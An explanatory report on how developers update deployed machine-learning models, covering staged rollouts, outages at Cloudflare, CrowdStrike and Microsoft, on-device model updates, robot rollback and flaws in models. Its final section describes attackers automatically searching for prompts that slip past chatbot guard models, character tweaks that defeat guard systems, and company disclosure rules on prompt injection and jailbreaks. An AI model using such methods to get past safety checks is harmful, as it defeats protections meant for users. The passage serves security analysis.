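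Engineers test a new technique on a small group of representative models, add it to a template if it works, and then rebuild the other models from the updated template. With 300 models and 10 techniques, teams working separately would have to tune up to 3,000 combinations. With templates, engineers tune the 10 techniques on the representative models and then do 300 fairly routine rebuilds.

Over two and a half years, the new models were on average 0.77% more accurate than the ones they replaced. This average covers only models that Meta launched, and including the failures lowers it to 0.74%. Engineering time per model fell by 92%, based on engineers' own reports of their hours. Deployment records also show that engineers with templates completed about ten model updates per cycle, compared with two for engineers without them.

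Liu and colleagues argue that templates help with repairs in the same way, because a bug in a template needs only one fix. They also expect faults to show up sooner, since a template behind 50 models gets 50 times the use of a single custom design. Both arguments are plausible, but the study measured improvements and reported no repair times. Each model also needs a rebuild before it benefits from a fix. Even in the last of the five half-yearly cycles, the models in the study made up only 40% of the fleet, so a fix released on the normal schedule could take more than six months to reach every model.

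If a template has a fault, the models built from it also share that fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise other companies to focus less on a change's average benefit and more on how many models it makes worse. Their own rule still accepts a technique that measurably harms up to 10% of the models in the test group. A small loss of accuracy in some advert models may be worth a larger gain elsewhere, but the same rule would be far too lax for correcting a medical or driving model.

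Meta does not use templates for every model. About 4.4% of the models performed poorly when engineers moved them to a template, and Liu and colleagues could not establish why. The company also keeps some models separate to try new ideas, and recommends moving only about 90% of a large fleet to templates. During an incident, the separate models do not help users of the other 90%, but they can help engineers diagnose the problem. If every model built from a template gets worse on the same day and the separate models do not, engineers have a good reason to suspect the template.

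Templates are probably worth the risk if a company can return each model to the previous template version, along with the matching features and indexes. Otherwise, it could find a fault in a template within an hour but have to rebuild hundreds of models to remove the fault.

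## How fast to spread an update

A developer with a corrected model or file still has to decide how quickly to send it out. Tencent can change the weights on 4,600 servers in seconds, while Waymo spent 23 days updating 444 cars after its two collisions in Phoenix. Updating every copy at once removes the old fault soonest, but if the update has its own fault, every copy gets it. In a staged rollout, the developer updates a small share of copies first and checks them before updating more. This limits the damage from a bad update, but the copies still waiting keep the old fault.

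### The steps of a staged rollout

*Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool that Meta uses to release software, settings and models. In spring 2023, the tool ran more than 30,000 release pipelines, about 44% of them for machine learning models.

A common plan at Meta has three stages. Conveyor first updates 1% of the copies, which serve as the canary. It then waits for a set "bake time" while a monitoring service measures crashes, errors, processor use, how much people use the product, and so on. Each measurement has a limit, which is either fixed, such as 90% of the processor's capacity, or relative to the copies still on the old version or to measurements from before the rollout. If every check passes, Conveyor updates 10% of the copies, waits and checks again, and then updates the rest. If a check fails, it stops and by default restores the earlier version.

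Comparing old and new copies of the system running at the same time is often the most useful check. A busy evening raises the load on both, so only a difference between them is evidence against the update.

Some models are too large for one machine, so Meta divides them into parts that run on separate machines. Combining parts from different versions gives wrong results. Conveyor therefore updates, say, 5% of the copies of every part together and sends 5% of the requests to those copies.

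Half of Meta's model rollouts finished within about 48 minutes, and 99% within about 2.7 hours. Waiting took up 58% of the time and the updates themselves 39%, so doubling the speed of delivery would have shortened a rollout by only a fifth. But one program that runs on every Meta machine goes out in 43 stages, which can take more than a week. Rarely used tools may need a bake time of eight hours, because a fault can't show up until somebody uses the tool.

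About 14.3% of the model rollouts failed, compared with 5.4% for ordinary services. Some rollouts failed because too many machines were unhealthy and time ran out, not because the update was bad. Health checks also raise false alarms. In 41.3% of deployments of Meta's largest services, engineers reviewed an alarm and let the rollout continue. Engineers who overrule alarms that often will probably overrule a real one at some point.

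Failed rollouts tended to stop very early or very late. A crash usually appears in the first small group, but a slight loss of speed may become noticeable only when a whole region runs the new version. Grubic and colleagues therefore recommend updating one complete region midway through. They also suggest starting in the morning, Monday to Thursday, so engineers have a full working day to handle any problems.

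In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts for the service that runs its customers' programs (Cloudflare, 2026). Each one spread in waves, beginning with customers on the free plan, and a new rollout often started before the previous one had finished. A company can therefore release several updates a day even if it updates its copies gradually.

### What staging costs and what it prevents

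Suppose again that a million phones misread signs 200 times a day between them, and that the maker has a fix. The maker updates 1% of the phones on the first day, reaches 10% on the second and 50% on the third, and finishes on the fourth. The unfixed phones make 198 wrong readings on the first day, 180 on the second and 100 on the third. An immediate update to every phone would prevent all 478.

Now suppose the fix stops the phones from working. If the maker notices during the first stage, staging limits the damage to 10,000 phones instead of a million.

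Let p be the chance that a fix is bad, h the harm from one event (here, a wrong reading) and c the harm from one broken device. Staging is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the harm it can be expected to allow:

p × 990,000c > (1 − p) × 478h

which is the same as

p > 478h ÷ (478h + 990,000c)

If an event is as harmful as a broken device, staging is worthwhile when the chance of a bad fix is above about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If an event is 1,000 times as harmful, staging is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 33%. A wrong speed reading usually does less harm than a dead phone, so the phone maker should stage almost any update. In a robotaxi, the event might be a collision with a cyclist, and the broken device might be a car that won't start. This is much closer to the second case.

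The formula assumes that the maker always catches a bad fix in the first stage. It also assumes that a bad fix leaves the old fault in place, so the 200 events a day continue whether or not the maker staged the fix. It counts every broken device equally, although a repair service that could handle 10,000 dead phones could not handle a million. Accounting for this strain on repairs would make staging look better.

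Meta's failure rates give a rough idea of p. If 14.3% of fixes were bad, staging would be better unless one event did as much harm as about 350 broken devices. At 5.4%, the threshold would be about 120 devices. Both rates probably overstate the share of bad updates. Developers later reverted or patched only 0.92% of completed ordinary releases. At that rate, the threshold would be about 19 devices.

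The maker can also change the plan:

| Plan | Extra events if the fix is good | Staging pays above this chance of a bad fix, if h = c | The same, if h = 1,000c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four daily stages | 478 | 0.05% | 33% |
| 1% for a day, then every device | 198 | 0.02% | 17% |
| Four daily stages, with a stopgap that prevents 90% of events | 48 | 0.005% | 5% |
| Four hourly stages | 20 | 0.002% | 2% |
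| Four hourly stages that catch only half of bad fixes | 20 | 0.004% | 4% |

Shortening the stages helps more than removing some of them. Hourly stages would be worth using at a much lower risk of a bad fix than daily ones, even if they let half of the bad fixes through to every device. How short a stage can be depends on how quickly a bad fix can be detected. A fix that crashes phones does so within minutes, but one that makes a chatbot's answers slightly worse may take days of use to detect.

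### The file that Cloudflare sent everywhere

By November 2025, Cloudflare was releasing its software in stages, but not its settings or the feature file for its bot model. It rebuilt that file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network at once, because bot operators change their methods quickly. A file held for a day of canary testing would have been 288 versions out of date.

The change that corrupted the file on 18 November was itself gradual. According to Cloudflare, engineers had started at 11:05 to give database users open access to some underlying tables, one part of the database at a time. The query that generated the feature file listed columns without specifying which set of tables to use. On the updated parts of the database, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, which doubled the size of the file and took it past the 200-feature limit. The traffic software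 could not handle a file over that limit. Keeping the old file would have prevented the outage.

Rolling out the database change in stages did not protect the network, because each bad file reached the whole network within moments. The staged rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because good and bad files alternated until every part of the database had the change.

Visitors handled by the newer version of the traffic software got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of people.

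The outage also hindered the repair. Cloudflare's login page depended on Turnstile, a test that tells people from bots. Turnstile was down, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Tools that record errors used so much processor time that they slowed the network further. Security controls kept some staff out of the systems they needed. The company's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

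Sixteen months earlier, in July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had caused a larger failure by sending a faulty settings file to Windows computers around the world without staging the release. Its customers could delay new versions of its software, but not these files. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that can't start can't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

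### An urgent change and a long reform

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025. While hurrying to protect its customers from a newly found security hole in React, popular software for building websites, it changed a setting in a tool that its security analysts use. The change reached the whole network in seconds. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind the network failed, and visitors saw blank pages.

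Two weeks later, Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". The company promised to roll out settings changes in stages, as it already did with software, to make each part of the network cope when another part failed, and to give staff a way to access their tools during an outage.

The programme then caused an outage itself. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. Staff used to remove a block by hand when a customer asked, and the programme aimed to replace such risky manual steps with automatic ones. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new cleanup task was meant to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. Because the task left one value in the request empty, the server returned every block, and the task started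 to delete them all.

The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC and withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks before an engineer shut it down. It had not reached the other three quarters because it worked through its list gradually, at about 22 blocks a minute. But a gradual change is a staged rollout only if something checks the results and can stop it. If an automatic check had stopped the task after five minutes, the loss would have been about 110 blocks. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare planned to add such a check for changes that spread too fast or too far.

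The repair took longer than the deletion. Reverting the code stopped the task but did not restore the data. Many customers could restore their own blocks, but the task had also removed the settings for about 300 others. Engineers had to resend those settings to every machine, and finished at 23:03. By this timeline the outage lasted 5 hours and 7 minutes, although the same account gives 6 hours and 7 minutes.

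On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. Most internal changes to settings now go out in stages through a new system, Snapstone, which monitors each stage and restores the old settings if something goes wrong. If a machine receives a feature file it can't read, it keeps the previous one, or if it has none, lets traffic through without checking for bots. More than 200 staff took part in a drill for working when their normal tools are down. AI reviewers check all code against written rules, one of which bans the shortcut that crashed the traffic software in November.

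Cloudflare expects that the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, since that fault caused obvious errors within minutes. A file that was readable but slightly wrong would be harder to catch, because machines would accept it and error counts might not rise.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American services failed within about a week. Many people suspected hurried security patches, which companies were releasing in huge numbers because AI had become good at finding flaws. The failures were in ordinary software and networks, and nobody traced them to a faulty machine learning model, but they are evidence about the risks of updating in general.

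Microsoft has published the most detail. Its email service and many related programs were unavailable to many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026). The cause was a defect in the Windows software on the servers that receive customers' connections. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect had arrived in a July update, passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. The tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm.

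Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the failure: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams program had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. (Microsoft's preliminary report had attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated problem the day before.) When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same defect. This shared defect caused a cascading failure, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

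No rollout of reasonable length would have caught this defect, because a canary would have had to run for months and receive an unusual load. The defect was also harder to remove because Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs in the United States. Funk and Freking (2026), in *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop*, report that a contractor had been replacing copper wires with fibre and had just installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA said the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed 25-year-old routers and disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The agency paused the installations and turned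 off the new routers.

The root cause was still in dispute days later. Senators wrote that identifying the failed device "does not establish why it failed". The manufacturer said its routers were working properly, according to Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026), while the FAA said that another of them, installed in Texas three weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned. The change was an equipment upgrade, not a security patch. The contractor was installing routers site by site, but this staging gave limited protection because, on the FAA's account, the sites shared a network and one new router could disrupt most of the country.

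JPMorgan Chase blamed its problems on a "software bug", and Apple said that an internal update had caused its outages, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Neither statement connects the failure to a security patch.

*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, botched patches for flaws found by AI were linked to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Its report relied on three unnamed people, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). An unnamed congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once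 "than the system was designed for" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

Senior officials gave more general explanations. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

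Hurried patches are therefore a reasonable guess at the cause of the failures at the banks and the NSA, but they do not fit the two outages with the best evidence. Failures could also have increased because there were more patches, even if nobody became less careful. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix were as likely to cause trouble as before, there would be about eight times as much trouble.

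Some security specialists accept this as a temporary drawback. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff did not always have time to test every update fully. He compared the situation to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison is fair for a serious flaw that attackers are using, but less helpful for the hundreds of smaller repairs a company could make one at a time.

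### Everywhere at once, or in stages

The case for an immediate global update is that sending a working fix to only 1% of affected people leaves the rest with a known danger in order to guard against a possible one. Attackers may also study the fix while most copies still lack it. Delays can also be long. Before a well-known Facebook outage in 2014, engineers had found the fault and written a fix, but it went unused for two months because nobody released a new version. A staged release would not necessarily catch the worst mistakes either, as Microsoft's July update showed.

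These arguments are strongest when each event does grave harm, no stopgap is available, and the fix is simple and easy to reverse. They also apply when a system has already failed. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare tested its old feature file, then sent it worldwide in six minutes. Most of the traffic that a bad file could have broken was already failing, so c was close to zero and waiting would have gained little.

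Supporters of mandatory staging can reply that a developer has to estimate p and h during an emergency, when both are easy to get wrong. An exception for urgent updates would cover the ones that people write in the greatest hurry. Cloudflare's change in December 2025 responded to a real danger, but it still took down more than a quarter of the applications on the network.

A canary can take minutes rather than days. In the November outage, an automated test caught the errors three minutes after they first reached customers. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes, it would probably have stopped the bad one. Its bot model would have been five minutes behind, which is a very small drawback even when defending against attackers.

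Staging matters most when a bad update could block the next one, as it did on the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed. In that case c includes a visit from a technician, and the developer can't rely on a quick correction. Staging also suits faults that already have a stopgap in place, because the wait harms few people.

A sensible rule would require at least a short canary for anything new, including settings and data files. It would let engineers make two kinds of change worldwide at once: switching a function off, and restoring a version that ran recently, after checking that it is still compatible with the systems around it. Switching a function off can also do harm, but engineers usually know in advance what will stop working.

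Developers can also make fast updates safer by changing the copies that receive them. If a machine rejects an unreadable file and keeps the old one, a bad file does very little harm, which lowers c and lets developers send updates faster. Cloudflare has similarly argued that, in security, the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch.

Companies with more patches than they can test would benefit from deciding which ones are urgent. About 100,000 software vulnerabilities became public in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If the same proportion applied to Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October, about 19 of them were for flaws that attackers were known to be using. A bank could have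 rushed those and staged the rest over several days, but it would have had to keep checking whether attackers had started using any of the other flaws.

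## Devices that update late or never

A company can offer a correction to every phone, laptop or private car on the same day, but it cannot force the devices to install the correction. Each device has to find the update, download it and switch to it, and the owner can delay most of these steps. Some devices never finish, and after about a month they cause nearly all the remaining harm.

### How an update reaches a device

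Google's Chrome browser can run Gemini Nano, a small language model, on the user's computer. *Model management in Chrome* (Google, 2025) describes how the browser updates the model. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads it in the background while the old one keeps working, and then switches without a restart. Each update downloads the whole model, because the weights can change so much between versions that computing and applying the differences would be slow.

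Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks doesn't trigger an update check. A first download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space, according to Android Authority, although the models take up only about 4. Google waives this requirement for computers that already have a model. If space later runs short, however, Chrome deletes the model, along with any fault in it, and downloads it again only when a website or other program requests it. Users can also delete the file, but 9to5Google (2026) notes that Chrome will download it again unless they turn off on-device AI.

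Many devices can recover from an update to the whole operating system that stops them from starting. They have two partitions, areas of storage that can each hold a complete copy of the system. The device runs from one partition and writes the update to the other. It checks that the update is signed and suits its hardware, then restarts from the new copy. If the new copy fails to start, the device returns to the old one. This check doesn't catch a worse model, because a phone that misreads signs still starts normally.

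| Step | What can delay it |
|---|---|
| Check for an update | The device is off or has no connection |
| Download | A slow or expensive connection, or too little storage |
| Compatibility test | Old hardware, or a missing system update |
| Installation | A low battery, or an owner who postpones it |
| Switch | The device is in use |
| Fallback | The new version fails, so the old fault stays until the next release |

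Some delays are outside the owner's control. In autumn 2025, some people with new iPhones could not download Apple's on-device models. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Issue on iPhone 17 and iPhone Air Models Now Fixed* (2025) reports that Apple apparently fixed the problem on its servers and never explained it.

### Updating the model separately from the system

Copilot+ PCs have a dedicated AI chip, and Microsoft updates the AI models on them separately from the main features of Windows, according to its *Windows Copilot+ AI components*. For two recent versions of Windows 11, Microsoft lists 13 release dates between April 2025 and April 2026, with gaps of up to nine weeks.

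Models delivered separately from the operating system can still depend on its updates. According to Microsoft's *KB5089864* (2026), one update to Phi Silica, the company's small language model, installs automatically, but only on computers that already have the latest general Windows update, so someone who has paused Windows updates will not get it. The same version of Phi Silica came out on 26 March 2026 for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, but not until 30 April for version 26H1. If it had corrected a fault, people with 26H1 would have had that fault for five weeks longer, whatever they did.

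Apple delivers its on-device model with the operating system. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists one version of the model for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, another for iOS 26.4 and a third for iOS 27.0. A person who delays a system update, perhaps because they dislike its design, also delays any correction to the model.

A new model can also cause regressions in other companies' apps. When the model changed in iOS 26.4, Apple advised app developers to retest their prompts and, if necessary, keep a different prompt for each version. Some apps also used adapters, small sets of extra weights that teach the model a particular task. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the model, and the training tools do not work with iOS 27. Chrome's adapters are also tied to a single model version, so each new version of Gemini Nano needs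 new ones.

Devices with the same operating system may run different models. In a forum thread, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee confirmed that from autumn 2026 the most powerful devices would run a more capable model than the rest. Chrome tests a computer's graphics speed and downloads a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano to match. A company that finds a fault in one model therefore has to check the other, and may have to build and test two corrections.

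### Why the last devices matter most

Suppose that 5% of devices never update, and that each of the others has a 20% chance of updating on any given day. The share still running the faulty model after t days is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^t

After 14 days, about 9% of devices, or 92,000 of a million, still haven't updated, and more than half of those never will. The table applies the curve to the million phones that together misread 200 signs a day.

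| Days since release | Phones still faulty | Share of these that never update | Wrong readings so far | Share from phones that never update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 249,000 | 20% | 821 | 9% |
| 14 | 92,000 | 54% | 1,048 | 13% |
| 30 | 51,000 | 98% | 1,249 | 24% |
| 95 | 50,000 | 100% | 1,900 | 50% |
| 365 | 50,000 | 100% | 4,600 | 79% |

If the maker doubled the daily chance of updating to 40%, it would prevent 475 wrong readings over the year. If it instead got half of the phones that never update to behave like the others, it would prevent 1,800. Finding out why some owners never update would therefore help much more than reminders that only make willing owners update sooner.

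The curve is probably optimistic, because owners have different habits. Suppose that half of the phones that do update have a 35% chance of updating each day and the other half have a 5% chance. The average still starts at 20%, but after 14 days 283,000 phones still have the fault instead of 92,000, because the quick phones update in the first few days and most of the remaining ones are slow.

Apple's figures show a similar slowdown for iOS 26, released on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of iPhones had it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reports 79% by 7 June 2026, after 265 days. About 0.7% of the remaining phones updated each day on average in the first 150 days, and 0.4% in the next 115. If a correction to the sign reader had spread at this pace, a million phones would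 have made roughly 25,000 wrong readings in those 265 days, about seven times as many as on the curve above.

Old hardware explains only part of the delay in updating. Every iPhone introduced in the previous four years could run iOS 26, yet 14% of them did not have it in June. Among all iPhones, 7% had a system older than iOS 18, at least two major versions behind, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026).

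These figures are only a rough guide to how a corrected model would spread. People have more reason to put off a large yearly upgrade than a small fix, so a fix might spread faster. But Apple counted only devices that used its App Store on the day of the count, which probably leaves out many neglected phones. A phone with iOS 26 could also still have the model from before version 26.4.

A maker could program the sign reader to switch itself off on any phone that has gone 30 days without an update. That would do more harm than good for this fault, because nearly all the readings it prevented would have been correct. It would be much easier to justify for a fault that could kill someone. The maker would have to build in the time limit before release, since phones that don't update will not receive it later.

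### Updating machines that move

A phone can switch models between two questions, but a robot may be carrying something and first has to reach a safe state, for example by putting down its load and lowering its arm. A car has to be parked and have enough charge to finish the installation. A robotaxi company can call its cars in for an update, but a private owner may drive every day and park in an underground garage with no signal.

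A robot's software can be replaced while the robot is moving. LITHE, a research system from 2026, can load a new program into a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second without interrupting the loop. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) study the harder problem of deciding whether a new version should take over. A web company can send 1% of its requests to a new version, but two versions can't safely control the same robot arm at once.

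The procedure has seven stages. The system registers the new version and checks whether the rest of the robot's software can still call it, limit what it does and recover if it fails. It then tests the new version in isolation. After that, the new version runs in shadow mode, receiving the same inputs as the old one but not controlling the robot. If the results are good enough, the new version takes over. The system then monitors the new version and can restore the old one if the new one's behaviour gets worse.

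Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They ran six rounds of updates 15 times and included some deliberately faulty versions. When every new version took over immediately, the arm ended with a success rate of 72.9%, but 60% of the versions activated in the last round led to unsafe behaviour. With the full procedure, the success rate was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. An arm that never updated succeeded 65.5% of the time. The checks therefore prevented unsafe activations but also removed about three quarters of the improvement, although results varied a lot between runs. Shadow mode caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation, all of which the isolated tests had missed.

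Rolling back an update is also harder for a robot. Suppose a new version picks up a glass and then fails, and the robot restores last week's software along with a saved record that its gripper is empty. If the old version opens the gripper to start its next task, the glass falls. The rollback therefore has to account for the arm's position and whatever it is holding, and restore the right task records and permissions as well as the program.

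An update can break a device's ability to roll back. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping program that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check that the rollback procedure relies on. A monitor that examines one action at a time doesn't detect the problem, because each grip stays within the force limit.

In another experiment, the team disturbed the arm after an update, for instance with noisy sensors or slow motors, and about 80% of rollbacks succeeded. They estimate that the success rate would fall to 58% if the system did not check in advance that it could recover from a failed update. Even 80% is low for a safety measure, and rollback was easier in the simulator than it would be on a real arm, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm might first have to move to a safe position while still in contact with an object.

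### Weights that nobody can recall

The adoption curve does not apply to released weights, because a downloaded file does not check for a newer version. The developer can publish a corrected model, describe the fault and ask download sites to remove the old one, but other people may upload it again. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from the download site Hugging Face, and other people re-uploaded copies.

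Many users fine-tune or compress released weights, and the resulting models may inherit the fault. Others will keep the old version because a product or an experiment depends on its behavior.

The programs that run such models could warn users about known faults. A program could compute a file's fingerprint, a short code that identifies its exact contents, and look it up in a list of faulty versions. This would work for unchanged copies but miss most fine-tuned and compressed ones, which have different fingerprints.

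Unlike customers of a closed service, users of released weights can try to repair a fault without waiting for the developer, but few have the skill or the computers to do it well. Since the first version may stay in use for years, a developer has good reason to test weights more thoroughly before release than a model it runs on its own servers.

### Corrections made by the owner

The owner of a device can sometimes correct a model without a central update. Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues built a system that lets people correct a phone when it misidentifies something in a photograph (*Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices*, 2025). They trained a large image model on pictures of food or flowers, then trained a small model that runs on phones to imitate the large one.

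The small model turns each photograph into a list of numbers. For each dish, the phone stores three typical lists, called prototypes, and it labels a new photograph with the dish whose prototype is closest. If the label is wrong, the owner can enter the right name, and the phone saves that photograph's list as an extra prototype. The model's weights stay the same, so the correction needs very little computing. When memory runs out, the phone discards a prototype, such as the least recently used one.

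On photographs of 101 kinds of dish, the small model was right 90.6% of the time before any corrections. One correction per dish fixed 51.1% of its errors and made 0.018% of the previously correct answers wrong. Five corrections per dish fixed 83.2% of the errors and made 0.179% of the correct answers wrong. Results for 102 kinds of flower were slightly better. The team also demonstrated the system on a Samsung phone.

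These results are encouraging, but one correction per dish means 101 corrections, and most owners would correct only the food they eat. The figures for several corrections may also be too high because, by the paper's definitions, the photographs that users label come from the same errors used to calculate the score. Each dish had only about 14 errors, so five labels could fix a third of them even if the phone learned nothing that applied to other photographs.

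The corrections worked mostly because of how the model was prepared before release. When Paramonov and colleagues trained the small model directly on food photographs, without a large model to imitate, one correction per dish fixed only 0.6% of the errors. A maker who wants owners to be able to correct a model has to design it for that from the start.

Local correction suits errors that one person sees repeatedly, such as a phone misnaming a dish they cook every week. It would do little for the sign reader, because the average owner would rarely encounter the fault and might not notice it while driving. Even if one owner corrected it, every other phone would still have the fault.

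Keeping owners' corrections on their phones also makes the copies differ, which the study did not examine. Two phones with the same software could name the same dish differently, and one might be wrong because its owner had entered the wrong name. The maker could no longer reproduce a complaint from the version number alone. After the next central update, the saved prototypes would no longer match, because the new model would turn the same photograph into different numbers. Owners would have to repeat every correction unless their phones had kept the original photographs and could process them again.

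## Faults that attackers can exploit

People usually trigger a fault by accident, but an attacker searches for an input that triggers it and then uses that input as often as possible. How often the fault occurs by chance is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do.

Suppose that 1 ordinary prompt in 100 million gets past a chatbot's guard model. A service that receives 100 million prompts a day would let through about one a day. An attacker who generates prompts with a program might succeed once in 10,000 tries on average, which gives a 63% chance of finding a working prompt within 10,000 tries. The attacker can then send that prompt a thousand more times and share it with others, and it will probably work on every copy of the system.

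Once a fix is published, attackers can study it to find the weakness and exploit it on devices that haven't installed the fix. In the earlier example of a million phones, 5% never update and each of the others has a 20% chance of updating each day. If attackers need 14 days to work out the weakness, 92,000 phones still have it when the attacks begin, compared with 810,000 if they need only one day. Doubling the daily chance of updating to 40% would still leave 620,000 phones open to attack after one day. A developer whose copies all run on its own servers can avoid this problem by correcting every copy before announcing anything.

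### Flaws in code and weaknesses in models

Security staff have a standard routine for a conventional vulnerability, such as a program that fails to check the length of an input. Someone reports the flaw, it gets a public identifier called a CVE number, and a programmer changes a few lines of code. Customers' scanning tools then look up which versions the flaw affects and list the machines that need the update.

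Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers too. Security staff organise their work around these numbers. For example, US government rules may require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, but "known" usually means listed in the national database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

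Mistakes in a machine learning library's code fit easily into this system, but weaknesses in the training method do not. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of software flaws, had published one notice of this kind, warning that attackers could cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights. The notice had no CVE number. If it had one, a scanner would have to flag nearly every modern classifier, and there would be no safe version to install.

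The limits of a weakness in a model are also hard to define. An engineer can state exactly when a flaw in code takes effect, for example that a name of 64 characters is safe but one of 65 overwrites memory. But a mark on a 30 speed limit sign might make a phone read it as 80 in seven photographs out of ten, depending on the light and the angle. Nobody can list every mark that would work, so blocking the reported one leaves many similar marks that still work.

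A model can become vulnerable without changing. Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs were not a security problem for machine learning until self-driving cars existed.

In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warned that patches for trained models would often be slow, expensive and incomplete. They described the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle changes to a picture. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, training used more than a billion images, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

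Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose every attack fools the original classifier and half fool the protected one. The protected classifier then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 25% of the images. If a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the protected classifier does less harm overall once attackers supply more than about 0.3% of the images. A photo album should probably keep the more accurate model, while a system that guards a building might need the protected one.

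Defending against one attack can also make another easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but easier to make a tank appear where there is none. Cost can also deter developers from fixing a fault. OpenAI once found a bug in GPT-3 but decided that it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated $4.6 million.

Retraining a model may bring back an old weakness, whereas a corrected line of code normally stays corrected in the next release. The risk is greater if the new training data lacks the examples that removed the weakness. The developer therefore has to keep each successful attack as a permanent test.

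Ordinary software differs partly in degree, since conventional fixes can also be incomplete or slow a computer down. One of Lohn and Hoffman's arguments is also weaker now. They wrote that published attacks on models were unreliable in practice, partly because a pattern painted on a missile launcher would have to fool a camera from every angle. An attacker who types text into a chatbot doesn't face that problem. In experiments published in 2025, small changes to the characters in a prompt got past many well-known guard systems, in some cases every time.

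### What companies accept as a flaw

A researcher who finds a weakness needs a way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI in their rules. Among companies that supply general models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI.

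The companies that did mention AI disagreed about which problems count.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
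| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, but they show clearly enough that companies accept reports that resemble conventional security problems or threaten their own property, and often exclude reports about what the model writes. Piao and colleagues also examined a public database of AI incidents, where most cases concerned harmful content.

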